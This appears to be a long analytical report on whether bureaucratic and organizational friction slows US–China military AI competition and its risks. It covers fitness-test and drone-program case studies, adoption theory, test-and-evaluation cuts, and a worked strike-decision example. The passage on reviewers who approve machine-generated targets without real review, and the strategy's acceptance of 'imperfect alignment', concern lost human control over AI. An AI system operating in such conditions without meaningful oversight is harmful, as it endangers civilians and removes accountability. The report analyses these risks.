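# Whether organizational friction slows military AI competition and its risks

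## The question and the ideas it rests on

Military AI competition is the effort by rival states, above all the United States and China, to use artificial intelligence in their armed forces sooner or better than each other. The uses range from office work and logistics to intelligence analysis, targeting and drone guidance. In 2015 a group of prominent AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would almost certainly follow, as the defense analyst Paul Scharre recounts in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Officials and scholars have argued about that prospect ever since. Much of the argument is about how long armed forces take to change the way they work. If they take decades, the race may be slower than the warnings suggest, and perhaps safer too, though both steps in that reasoning are open to dispute.

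The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War) provides evidence both that military organizations change slowly and that they can change fast. The Army's fitness test is an example of slow change. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, describes it from the standpoint of a former Army aviation officer. In 2013 the Army set out to replace its decades-old routine of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run with a better measure of fitness. It spent four years on research, piloted a six-event test in 2017 and made it official in 2022. Problems lingered, Congress got involved, and the Army introduced another version in June 2025, twelve years after it began. The new test's five events, listed in the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new fitness test of record to strengthen readiness and lethality*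 (2025), still include a push-up and a two-mile run.

The fast case is GenAI.mil, a Pentagon-wide portal to commercial generative AI models, which produce text, images or code on request. It opened in December 2025, and by the following September 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used it (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

The fitness test required more of the organization than the portal did. Every soldier has to take the test, and every unit has to find the equipment and time to run it, while the portal needed little more than a login. In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the portal grew partly because staff already used such tools in private life and knew what they could do.

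### From invention to effective use

This report distinguishes between invention, purchase, adoption and effective use. A technology has been invented once someone has a working version, and for AI that is mostly private companies. A purchase consists of a contract and a delivery. Adoption begins when an armed force starts using the technology regularly. Effective use begins when the technology makes the force better at its job, which usually requires new training, units and doctrine (the official guidance on how to fight).

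The Army's Shadow drone shows that a military can adopt a technology without using it effectively, so measuring adoption alone can make an ineffective program look successful. The Army began experimenting with pairing Shadows with Apache attack helicopters in 2014 and kept the program going until 2025. The drone took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that the helicopters handled easily, so units began leaving their Shadows at home when they deployed to combat. The Army still named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

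User counts for GenAI.mil need similar care. Michael said in June 2026 that they concerned "the average employee" and not the troops fighting under Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. His examples were clerical, such as writing a job description, or a report to Congress that took five hours of staff time instead of 200. Those savings are real, but they are little evidence of fighting power.

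### Organizational friction

Steckler sorts the barriers to military AI into eight groups, including unsolved technical problems, weak industrial capacity, culture, bureaucracy and testing. Organizational friction refers to the barriers that come from the institution rather than from technical or industrial limits. It is the delay and loss between having a working technology and using it effectively, caused by budgets, rules, culture, old systems, training and approval.

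Replicator, a program the Pentagon launched in 2023 to deliver thousands of autonomous drones and other uncrewed systems within 18 to 24 months, ran into most of these obstacles. To save time, its leaders used money the services already had instead of seeking a separate budget line. The services then insisted on their existing contracting procedures, and a committee of the military branches chose which aircraft to buy. Most of the purchases were Switchblades, small drones that loiter over an area and then dive onto a target, at roughly $100,000 each. One office managed the Switchblade as an aircraft and another managed it as a munition. Because early testing was limited, it was not ready for the heavy electronic jamming in Ukraine. By the August 2025 deadline, Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones, and the units that received them got no new doctrine on how to use them.

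Software doesn't have to be manufactured, but it still has to pass security review. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, that its chatbot would join the portal. It went live on 31 August, after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Even after a tool is approved, an officer can decline to use it. During the Navy's fighting with Houthi forces from Yemen in 2024, a warship captain delayed installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about relying on it in combat. Steckler blames the lack of doctrine and training.

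The present Pentagon leadership sees much of this as an obstacle. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) set a target of fielding the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. It also listed "blockers" to eliminate, including rules on data sharing, security authorizations, contracting, hiring, and test and evaluation, and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not in statute. The list mixes paperwork with safeguards such as test and evaluation, the formal checks that a system works, and works safely, before or during use. Reducing these checks lets a force field systems faster, but it then knows less about what it is fielding.

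### What the technology does

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few companies build. By late 2026 these models write and repair software, work through large sets of documents and answer expert questions in many fields. An AI agent is a system, usually built on such a model, that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human direction. Pentagon staff built more than 100,000 simple agents on GenAI.mil in its first months. The January strategy goes much further, with plans for agents that help manage battles, from campaign planning to the steps that end in a strike. Steckler calls agents a meaningful advance but thinks they are still not accurate or consistent enough for high-stakes decisions.

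Most AI in military operations is narrower. The Maven Smart System, the US military's AI-assisted intelligence and targeting platform, has relied mainly on computer vision, which picks out objects in images. An official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom Steckler cites, said that computer vision raised the pace of targeting from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, a frontier model from Anthropic, raised it to 5,000. On drones, AI can recognize a vehicle, navigate without satellite signals, or, when jamming cuts the radio link, hold course toward a target the pilot has already chosen. One study that Steckler cites found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets in Ukraine from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though each drone still needed a human pilot.

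Scharre compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a missile. Economists call these general-purpose technologies. They have many uses, but their full benefits come only after people reorganize other things around them. The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 suggests how limited the benefits can be before that reorganization. Maven sped up the strikes enormously, but in Steckler's judgment this brought no strategic success and did not change how the United States fights.

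### Arms races and ordinary competition

An arms race is a faster-than-normal military build-up by rivals responding to each other. The term became prominent in the late 19th century, when Britain and its European competitors tried to outbuild one another in warships, according to James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington research institute. Battleships were easy to count, but later scholars looked for a measure that would work for other weapons. Scharre uses Michael Wallace's 1979 measure, which requires abnormal growth in military spending by two or more states at once. The states must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defense policies, and their rivalry, rather than domestic forces, must drive the growth. Wallace took spending growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, as the historical norm. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or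 25 percent.

By that standard, a state that replaces old equipment with new is merely modernizing, even if it has a particular rival in mind. Competition can still do harm at ordinary levels of spending. In international relations, a security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Scharre considers military AI competition a security dilemma because he finds the spending too small for an arms race. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he describes an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the organization whose culture can absorb the technology.

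Officials use the word "race" more loosely. The January strategy says that "speed wins" and requires managers to track how quickly they deploy AI and how many people adopt it. Two states could race hard in this sense while their total military budgets grew at the usual rate.

### The dangers of speed

In discussions of risk, "speed" can mean how quickly a force fields a new system or how quickly that system acts once it is in use.

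Hurried fielding puts untested systems into use, which causes accidents. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. Machine learning adds new ways for a system to fail, and an accident with an armed system at a tense moment could start fighting that nobody intended. The Osprey program's manager blamed a funding deadline, and no foreign rival was involved, so competition would add to a pressure that already exists in peacetime.

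Military AI that operates fast could escalate a conflict faster than leaders can follow. If one side's machines react sooner than people can, the other side has reason to automate as well, and political leaders' own forces may act before the leaders have decided anything. Scharre points to stock markets, where automated trading has contributed to crashes within minutes. Exchanges now halt trading when prices move too fast, but states have no regulator above them to impose such a pause.

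The same pressure can end in a loss of human control, even without a fully autonomous weapon. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, a report on an October 2025 conference at the University of Pennsylvania, Henry and Shattuck warn that a person who faces more machine output than anyone could check ends up approving it without real review. Conference participants worried that AI would add uncertainty and haste to a crisis, though they did not expect it to overturn nuclear deterrence.

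Slow adoption could help with hurried fielding if someone uses the extra time for testing. It helps less with combat at machine speed because it only delays the problem, and whether the delay does any good depends on what governments agree to or learn in the meantime.

### Three claims and four views

People who find slow military adoption of AI reassuring often combine three claims that each need their own evidence: that adoption is slow, that slow adoption slows the AI race, and that a slower race is safer.

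Military AI competition can move fast even when adoption is slow, because governments respond to what they expect a rival to have as well as to what it has fielded. A slow bureaucracy can also prompt its leaders to demand haste. The January strategy, for example, describes military AI as a race and therefore directs officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend.

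A slow race can also be unsafe. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from conception to first operational deployment, but it went into production before its first test flight. The Pentagon's acquisition chief later called that decision "acquisition malpractice". Scharre concludes from such cases that a slow bureaucracy does not protect against poor testing and premature fielding.

The main views of military AI competition part company over these claims:

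- Armed forces change so slowly, because of their budgets, culture, training and procurement, that fears of a rapid AI arms race are exaggerated.
- General-purpose AI agents could do much of the slow work themselves, which would make past delays a poor guide to future ones.
- The decisive contest is the one among AI developers for better models and more computing power, a contest that the essays in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) examine, and the pace of armies does little to slow it.
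- Fear of falling behind is dangerous however slowly weapons reach the field, because, as Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, it rewards shortcuts on safety and gives the rival a reason to speed up.

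## The view that slow-moving armed forces make a rapid AI race unlikely

Scholars of military innovation have long argued that a new technology does little for an armed force until the force changes how it works. If that holds for AI, a rival's latest model or drone contract is a poor guide to its strength over the next few years, and governments have less reason to rush. Not all the scholars whose evidence supports this view draw that conclusion. Michael Horowitz, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe write mainly about the balance of power, and Steckler wants the US military to adopt AI faster. Their findings still provide a serious case against expecting a rapid race.

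### Money and organizational change

Under what Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, calls adoption-capacity theory, two requirements determine how fast a military innovation spreads. He calls them "financial intensity" and "organizational capital", according to a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of his 2010 book. The financial requirement depends on the cost of each unit and on whether commercial firms already make the underlying technology. The organizational requirement depends on how much the innovation disrupts what a force sees as its main task, and on whether it threatens the officers who rose through the old way of fighting.

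The aircraft carrier is the standard example. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) writes that the Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 but used its planes mostly to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy them and failed. By 2018, China's navy had worked on carrier operations for twenty years and was only beginning to do them well.

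A state that needs twenty years to copy a rival's innovation can't quickly match it, but it can still spend heavily on something else, such as missiles to sink its rival's aircraft carriers. The theory therefore gives a better reason to expect slow imitation than to expect little competition.

Horowitz expected the amount of organizational change AI requires to depend on how it is used. Software that sorts drone footage, the original purpose of Maven, does not threaten anyone's career or change how the services are structured. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, was a potential challenge to crewed aviation, and the US military declined to fund it.

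### The precedent of electricity

Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, give a reason to expect AI in particular to take a long time to adopt. They build on economists' work on general-purpose technologies, of which electricity is the classic example. American factories gained most from electricity after they gave each machine its own motor, a change that spread rapidly only in the 1920s, four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb.

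Ding and Dafoe expect the same pattern in armed forces. A general-purpose technology should improve many military activities a little rather than produce one decisive weapon. It should also strengthen a military indirectly, by making the factories that supply it more productive, and the technology's largest effects should come late.

Their main case is the electrification of warfare, for which a longer draft, Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021), gives the dates. Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet carried wireless telegraphy by 1900. But in 1914 the Royal Navy still had only a patchy global network, and Germany did not equip its air force with a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Skilled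 people were also scarce. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, compared with about $100 for a civilian with similar skills.

These dates depend on which use one picks. The draft puts the Army's widespread adoption of electrically fired guns as late as the Vietnam War because it counts the electric minigun, but few people would conclude from this that armies were slow to electrify until the 1960s. The radio dates are more persuasive, since radio mattered to every service and the obstacles are well documented.

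Submarines appeared in the same period and also changed warfare, but they had few uses outside it. The first modern ones date from around 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets. Russia's weak electrical industry left its army almost without signal equipment at its defeat at Tannenberg in 1914, but the country came much closer to matching Britain in submarines. Ding and Dafoe infer that a narrow weapon can spread quickly among rivals, while a general-purpose technology spreads slowly and favors states with a strong civilian industry to support it.

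The draft estimates that AI's period of slow development could extend as far as the 2050s if AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the deep-learning advances of the early 2010s. It also cites evidence that general-purpose technologies now produce benefits sooner than they used to. The published article cautions that one historical case can support only limited conclusions, and it notes that some AI systems, unlike electricity, act autonomously.

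In *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), Ding argues that national strategists are wrong to assume that the country that makes the key breakthroughs will gain the most from them. In the decades before 1914, the United States did not build the world's most sophisticated machinery, but it spread machine tools through almost every branch of industry. By 1907 it had more than twice as much machine horsepower per manufacturing worker as Britain or Germany. Ding is writing about economic power, but if the argument also holds for military power, governments have little reason to treat each Chinese or American model release as a shift in the military balance.

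### Where the time goes

Steckler's eight barriers show how delays build up inside one present-day military. Most of the examples are about drones, which Steckler chose as a hard case. The table sorts the barriers by whether they mainly delay purchase or effective use.

| Barrier | Example from Steckler | What it mainly delays |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that run on small onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions | Purchase, because no adequate product exists yet |
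| Politics | For over a decade the Air Force has tried to retire the Global Hawk drone and spend the money on a better one, and Congress has repeatedly refused | Purchase |
| Industrial capacity | Chinese drones hold 90 percent of the US commercial market, and one manufacturer puts the cost of American-built drones at 100 times as much | Purchase |
| Bureaucracy | A single joint office has run the F-35 fighter program since 2001, and the program still had over a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth | Purchase |
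| Testing and evaluation | The Navy's Fire Scout helicopter drone first flew about a year after its 2012 contract and got clearance for operations in 2019 | The step from purchase to use |
| Culture | In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation center argued against more drones because they would take away from crewed aircraft | Both |
| Integration | Ukrainian soldiers say a drone pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, while a new US Army course lasts three weeks | Effective use |
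| Human oversight | Pilots recall waiting five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Effective use |

Money and political attention mostly reduce the barriers to purchase. US defense appropriations reached roughly $1 trillion in 2026, and annual venture investment in defense technology rose from $7 billion a decade ago to nearly $50 billion in 2025. The Pentagon has also abolished its slow joint process for writing requirements and put groups of programs under single executives.

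The barriers to effective use respond less to either. A defense secretary can order new weapons into service, but Steckler thinks it could take years to persuade hundreds of thousands of officers and sergeants that the weapons will help them fight. The United States may therefore start buying AI systems much faster than it learns to use them. A rival can count purchases more easily than it can judge training or doctrine, so it may see a rapid build-up even though American commanders don't yet trust the equipment.

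### Replicator and the Apache–Shadow pairing

Replicator's main delay came before delivery. Hundreds of drones had arrived by the deadline, less than half of the "thousands" promised, even on the lowest reading of that word. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day. Most of its expendable drones cost less than $1,000 each, while one of Replicator's Switchblades costs roughly $100,000. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, had presented the use of existing funds as a way to avoid "new bureaucracy", but those funds were still subject to the services' contracting rules.

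The same military has also bought a drone quickly. In summer 2025, SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone. LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year later. The contract came through a program for speeding up purchases, and the company had reverse-engineered the drone from Iran's Shahed, which had already proved itself in war. This case suggests that the delay in buying simple weapons depends partly on choices the Pentagon can change. But one success on this scale doesn't overturn the general pattern, and nobody yet knows how many LUCAS drones the company can make.

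The problems with pairing the Apache helicopter and the Shadow drone arose after they had been bought. An Army task force had earlier succeeded in pairing Apaches with several kinds of drone in Iraq in 2006. The colonel in command said the share of successful missions rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. The task force kept changing its equipment and assigned each aircraft according to the mission.

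The program that began in 2014 had a narrower purpose. The Army was retiring its scout helicopters and wanted a stopgap. It chose the Shadow drone because it was familiar and Apache pilots could take control of it. But the pilots already had more work than they could comfortably handle. A former Shadow operator told Steckler that infantry units had valued the drone for surveillance, while aviation units saw it as "just a liability". The Army had no good channel for such complaints. It kept the program going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2024, months after announcing that the program would end, the Army was still publishing papers that praised pairing the two aircraft.

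The nineteen years from the Iraq experiment to the program's end are good evidence that effective use comes slowly, but weaker evidence that a slow military will spend less. The Army bought, deployed and praised the system for a decade while getting little from it. Wallace measures arms races by growth in military spending, so money that produces no fighting power still counts toward one.

### The inference written out

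The argument from slow adoption to a slow race needs four premises:

1. AI adds greatly to fighting power only after an armed force changes its training, units, doctrine and command to suit it.
2. Armed forces take years or decades to make such changes unless a major war forces them to.
3. The main rivals are all slow enough that none can pull far ahead before the others respond.
4. States build up rapidly against each other only when a rival's fighting power is growing rapidly.

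If all four hold, a rapid AI arms race is unlikely outside a major war.

In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre said AI accounts for roughly 1 percent of the US defense budget, which is consistent with this conclusion. The examples of electricity, aircraft carriers and the Army's drones support the claim that armed forces reorganize slowly, but Steckler accepts that a major war would remove many of the obstacles.

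None of that evidence shows that states wait for a rival's fighting power to grow before they react, and the history of electricity suggests that they don't. Britain and its competitors raced to build warships in the same decades in which their forces were slowly electrifying. Ding and Dafoe themselves describe electricity as central to the dreadnought, the most advanced battleship of the time, because electrical instruments let its heavy guns fire accurately at long range under central control. Drones or AI-assisted targeting could likewise become the focus of a fast race today, even if AI spreads slowly through armed forces as a whole. The argument is therefore strongest against a race to remake whole armed forces with AI, and it gives much less reason to rule out a race in one or two kinds of weapon.

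### Whether hardware predicts software

Much of military AI is software rather than expensive hardware like carriers, helicopters and dreadnoughts. Horowitz observed in 2018 that software-based capabilities often spread faster than hardware-based ones. Training an advanced model takes a lot of computing power, but running a finished one takes far less. The Modern War Institute at West Point argues that because researchers publish their methods and companies release models openly, rivals can now replicate an AI advance within months or even weeks, whereas earlier technologies took years or decades.

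Replicating a model is still only the first step in using it. The US Navy took fifteen years to adopt radio because its captains disliked losing independence, not because the equipment was hard to get, and software can provoke the same reaction. Steckler expects software-only tools to avoid the factory problems but face many of the others, including unreliable answers, disorganized military data and commanders' reluctance to hand over decisions. Lt. Gen. Lawrence Ferguson, who commands the Army's special operations forces, told senators in May 2026 that AI was no replacement for human decision-making. Software also needs data centers, and the Pentagon has asked Congress for $4.2 billion to build its own AI infrastructure.

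Horowitz's distinction between Maven and the X-47B is probably a better guide to how quickly armed forces adopt AI than the distinction between software and hardware. They adopt it quickly where it speeds up existing work and leaves the chain of command in place, and slowly where it would change who commands, who gets promoted or what a unit is for. Targeting in the Iran campaign fits the first description. So does cyberwarfare, where Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption because AI already operates in a digital environment and needs no supply lines there.

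The argument from slow adoption holds for the deep reorganization that would bring AI's full military benefits, but not for some of the uses that worry people most. Faster targeting and cyberattacks can make a crisis more dangerous without any reorganization.

### Whether American delays predict Chinese ones

Almost all the detailed evidence of organizational friction comes from the United States, where the government publishes its budgets and audits and former officers write candidly about failure. But the argument also depends on China's armed forces being slow.

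Some evidence suggests that China's armed forces will be slow to adopt AI. The evidence in Ding's *China's AI Implementation Gap* comes from the civilian economy. In 2018 more than 85 percent of US firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. China ranked 83rd on an international index of access to information technology, 67 places behind the United States, and a Chinese ministry estimated a shortage of 5 million AI workers. If armed forces depend on civilian industry for a general-purpose technology, as Ding and Dafoe argue, these weaknesses should slow the Chinese military too. But the figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and they don't directly measure how Chinese military units adopt new systems.

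Ruzic (2026), in the US Army War College article *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, reaches a more worrying conclusion by comparing three ways of buying military AI. The Western model puts testing, legal review and documentation first, and typically takes five to ten years from concept to deployment. Russia accepts more failures and learns from combat. The main example is the Lancet, an attack drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000 and had roughly 2,800 documented strikes by mid-2024. When operators report a weakness, the manufacturer responds within weeks. China, in Ruzic's account, combines the strengths of both models by channeling commercial AI into military use, setting technical standards centrally and backing the industry in peacetime.

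The Russian part of the comparison has the firmest evidence, although the 77.7 percent hit rate is Russia's own claim. That evidence comes from a country at war improving a single weapon, the Lancet. Ruzic treats Ukraine as a wartime system that other countries can't copy in peacetime, yet the Lancet's rapid improvement began after 2022 under similar pressure. The Lancet is therefore weak evidence of how fast Russia would adopt AI in peacetime, and weaker still for AI as a general-purpose technology.

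On China, Ruzic acknowledges relying on public signs, such as official statements and exercises, because outsiders can't observe the institutions themselves. In one exercise off Zhuhai, uncrewed boats patrolled and intercepted targets together. An exercise shows that a system can work on a chosen day. The US Army could have produced equally impressive evidence that its Apache helicopters and Shadow drones worked together, and it did publish papers saying so, while units in the field were leaving the drones behind.

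The possibility that China will adopt military AI faster than the United States still deserves weight. ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, a discussion with Horowitz, raised the worry that American companies would lead in breakthroughs while the US government lagged in using them, and that China might get the technology later but benefit sooner. The public evidence gives no good reason to assume either that China will be as slow as the United States or that it has escaped the problems every other large military has had.

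### Whether equally slow rivals are safer

Suppose both sides do turn out to be slow. Neither could then gain a decisive lead overnight, and that removes one reason for panic.

Equal delay is reassuring only if each side knows that the other is slow. Chinese procurement is opaque, though American weaknesses are easy to read about. Ruzic describes articles in the Chinese military's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, in which the strategist Wang Ronghui proposes to overload an enemy faster than its procedures can cope. In Ruzic's reading, Wang wants to exploit the delays that Western forces accept for human review and certification. One side can then see a safeguard that slows the other as a weakness worth attacking, which puts the slower side under pressure to drop it.

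Friction in the American military also leads people to argue for moving faster. Ruzic and Steckler document the slowness because they want it fixed, and both fear that the United States will otherwise have to learn during a war. Steckler wants to keep testing and human accountability while removing other obstacles, but a government in a hurry may weaken those safeguards too. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts to its weapons-testing office of nearly 74 percent of the staff and 80 percent of the office's budget.

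Those cuts affect the step between purchase and use, where slowness does the most for safety, and they do not speed up training or doctrine. If both rivals follow this course, each could quickly field systems that its own troops understand poorly. The slow transformation of the two armed forces would then offer little protection against an accident.

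## The argument that AI makes data and human judgment more valuable in war

Most of the delays on Steckler's list come from budgets, careers, training and rules, and a determined government could shorten many of them. Economist Avi Goldfarb and international relations scholar Jon Lindsay give a reason to expect friction even then. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that AI makes one part of a decision easier, which raises the value of the parts it does not supply. A force that buys a lot of AI may then run short of reliable data and of people able to decide what the AI should be used for.

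### Prediction and its complements

Economists call two goods complements when people use them together. If bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and want more butter. A new technology can replace one thing while raising the value of its own complements. Cars replaced horse-carts but created work for road builders and mechanics.

To apply this to AI, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, split a decision into four parts:

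- **Data** is information about people and events, such as drone footage or intercepted messages.
- **Prediction** fills in missing information from the data at hand. Recognizing a vehicle in a photograph counts as prediction, and so does translating a sentence.
- **Judgment** sets the value of each possible outcome. In an armed force it covers the aims of a mission and the limits on it, such as the rules for opening fire.
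- **Action** carries out the choice.

Officers call a very similar cycle the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Machine learning mainly improves the second step. Lindsay (2023) uses the example of a weather forecast in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. Software can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

Machines have taken over other parts of the cycle before. Engines and artillery mechanized much of the action, and digital networks later automated much of the data collection. Guided weapons let smaller forces hit more precisely, but those forces needed more complex command systems. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to shift human work in the same way rather than remove it.

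### A strike decision in numbers

Suppose a classifier, software that sorts objects into categories, gives a 90 percent chance that an approaching vehicle is hostile. The commander can strike or hold fire. Let W be the loss from striking a harmless vehicle and M the loss from letting a hostile one through, and suppose a correct decision causes no loss. One in ten such vehicles is harmless, so the average loss is 0.1 × W from striking and 0.9 × M from holding fire. Striking is therefore better only if W is less than nine times M.

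The table sets M at 1 and varies the rest. The numbers are invented.

| Actual chance that the vehicle is hostile | Cost of a wrong strike (W) | Average cost of striking | Average cost of holding fire | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Strike |
| 90% | 20 | 2.0 | 0.9 | Hold fire |
| 99% | 20 | 0.2 | 0.99 | Strike |
| 99% | 200 | 2.0 | 0.99 | Hold fire |
| 70%, though the screen shows 90% | 5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | Hold fire |

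The first two rows have the same prediction but opposite answers. The first might describe a vehicle driving at an outpost across empty desert, and the second a vehicle on a road full of families leaving a city. Some of the difference between 5 and 20 can be predicted, such as how many people are nearby. Deciding how much their lives should count against the lives of the soldiers at the outpost requires judgment, which the classifier's 90 percent doesn't include.

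The last row shows why data matters. Perhaps, after the developers trained the classifier, the enemy switched to the pickup trucks that local farmers drive. The screen still shows 90 percent, so the commander strikes, which is the wrong decision given the harm assigned to each error.

In the third row, better prediction changed the answer without any change in values, which is awkward for the theory. As the chance approaches 100 percent, only an extreme value of W would justify holding fire, so good enough prediction makes judgment less important within a single decision. The economic theory behind the argument allows for this. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019), the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgment depends heavily on whether it lets an organization automate the whole decision. The military version of the argument must therefore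 also assume that near-certainty is rare in war and that readily available prediction multiplies the number of decisions people face.

### Which tasks suit machines

A headquarters could decide in advance how much worse a wrong strike is than a missed threat, and that one judgment would then apply to thousands of cases. If a wrong strike is five times as bad, the rule is to fire when the probability that the target is a threat is above 83 percent. If it is twenty times as bad, the threshold rises to 95 percent. Lindsay thinks full automation may be feasible when an organization can write its decision as "if X then Y" and has plenty of data for telling X from not-X.

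Many decisions vary too much for that. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare them to treating diabetes or depression, where the right treatment differs from patient to patient even when the diagnosis is certain. Someone has to judge each prediction as it arrives, so authority moves down the organization. Their grid combines the two conditions:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgment** | Machines have the advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
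| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence and planning) | People have the advantage (strategy and command) |

The clerical jobs that Michael credits to GenAI.mil belong in the first cell. The risky cell is the one where a force has clear orders but poor data, because a machine can then efficiently carry out the wrong strike.

The grid is more useful for predicting where automation will go wrong than where armed forces will try it. Whole activities are also hard to place in a single cell. In the Iran campaign, the US military had plenty of imagery, and an analyst's question about a given building may have had a clear answer. It was much harder to say what the strikes as a whole were meant to achieve. Steckler's verdict that faster targeting brought no strategic success fits this distinction.

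In war, many tasks fall outside the first cell. Online retailers and delivery firms have millions of similar transactions to learn from, along with shared standards and courts to enforce contracts. Wars are rare, and the enemy has good reason to behave in ways that nobody has recorded. Lindsay also finds it ironic that AI is expected to speed up combat, because machine learning works best when the thing it has learned changes slowly, and faster combat would make its training data go out of date sooner.

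His historical case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its advisory panel on computing and published his objections in 1985. Parnas argued that the software would have to work the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes, against missiles and decoys whose characteristics nobody could know beforehand. Ordinary military software became reliable because people kept repairing it, but a missile war would leave no time for repairs. The Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and soldiers in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers.

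Parnas was writing about an older kind of programming, but the lack of realistic tests is a problem for machine learning too. But missile defense is an extreme case. A long war on the scale of Ukraine's produces a lot of data about what works. The shortage of data should be worst at the start of a war, or when an enemy changes tactics. Lindsay himself expects automation to do best where military work is routine.

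### More complicated forces and new targets

The first of Goldfarb and Lindsay's two strategic conclusions is that forces relying on AI will become more complicated. Junior personnel will have to decide whether to trust a prediction, whether the data behind it still fit the situation, and whether acting on it serves the mission. In the 1990s General Charles Krulak of the US Marine Corps wrote of the "strategic corporal", a junior leader whose choices can have political consequences. Goldfarb and Lindsay think this corporal will now also need to be able to reprogram a faulty system under pressure. Faster operations also bring more units, agencies and allies into contact, each with its own priorities.

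Generals may respond by taking decisions back from their subordinates. James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen, writing for the think tank CSIS, warns of "tactical generals" who use detailed live information to manage small units from afar. Young officers would then get less practice at deciding for themselves and be badly prepared if an enemy cut their communications.

The second conclusion is that rivals will attack whatever the AI depends on. They can corrupt the data or adopt tactics that the system was not trained on. They can also exploit confusion over aims by spreading disinformation, dividing allies or presenting targets that are morally hard to strike. Wars could then become longer and less decisive, which is almost the opposite of the usual fear that AI will make them too fast to control. Both can be true of the same war, since it can include very fast exchanges of fire and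 still last for years.

The first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine gave this argument some early support. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* that AI was helping mostly behind the lines, with intelligence analysis, supply and cybersecurity, and that it was prolonging the war by helping the defender. Better data analysis might not have corrected Russia's worst mistakes, which came from isolated leaders who expected little resistance. AI guidance has since become important to Ukrainian drones, so the essay's description of AI as mainly a supporting technology is now dated. The war has been long, but AI is only one of many possible reasons.

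### Delay that more computing power does not remove

More computing power lets a state train better models and run more of them, but it can't supply records of a war that hasn't happened or settle an argument between allies about what they are fighting for. Brenner's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026) adds that corrupted data, legal limits, secrecy rules and deception by an enemy's AI may also leave a government without the information it needs to avoid surprise.

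More computing power can create a queue of targets awaiting human review. If an officer spends five minutes reviewing each proposed target, a hundred targets take about eight hours, or roughly one person's working day. Reviewing the 5,000 targets a day reported for Maven with Claude would take more than 400 hours, or the full-time work of about 52 people. The force can add reviewers, which makes the organization larger and slower, or it can reduce the judgment applied to each strike by spending less time on each target or having a commander approve whole categories in advance.

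This also affects how rivals should measure each other's strength. In *The More Dismal Science*, a response to economists working on AI, Lindsay (2024) objects to treating military power as simply the product of data, chips and algorithms. If he is right, a lead in computing power is by itself weak evidence of who would win a war, though it may still alarm a rival.

### Whether language models already exercise judgment

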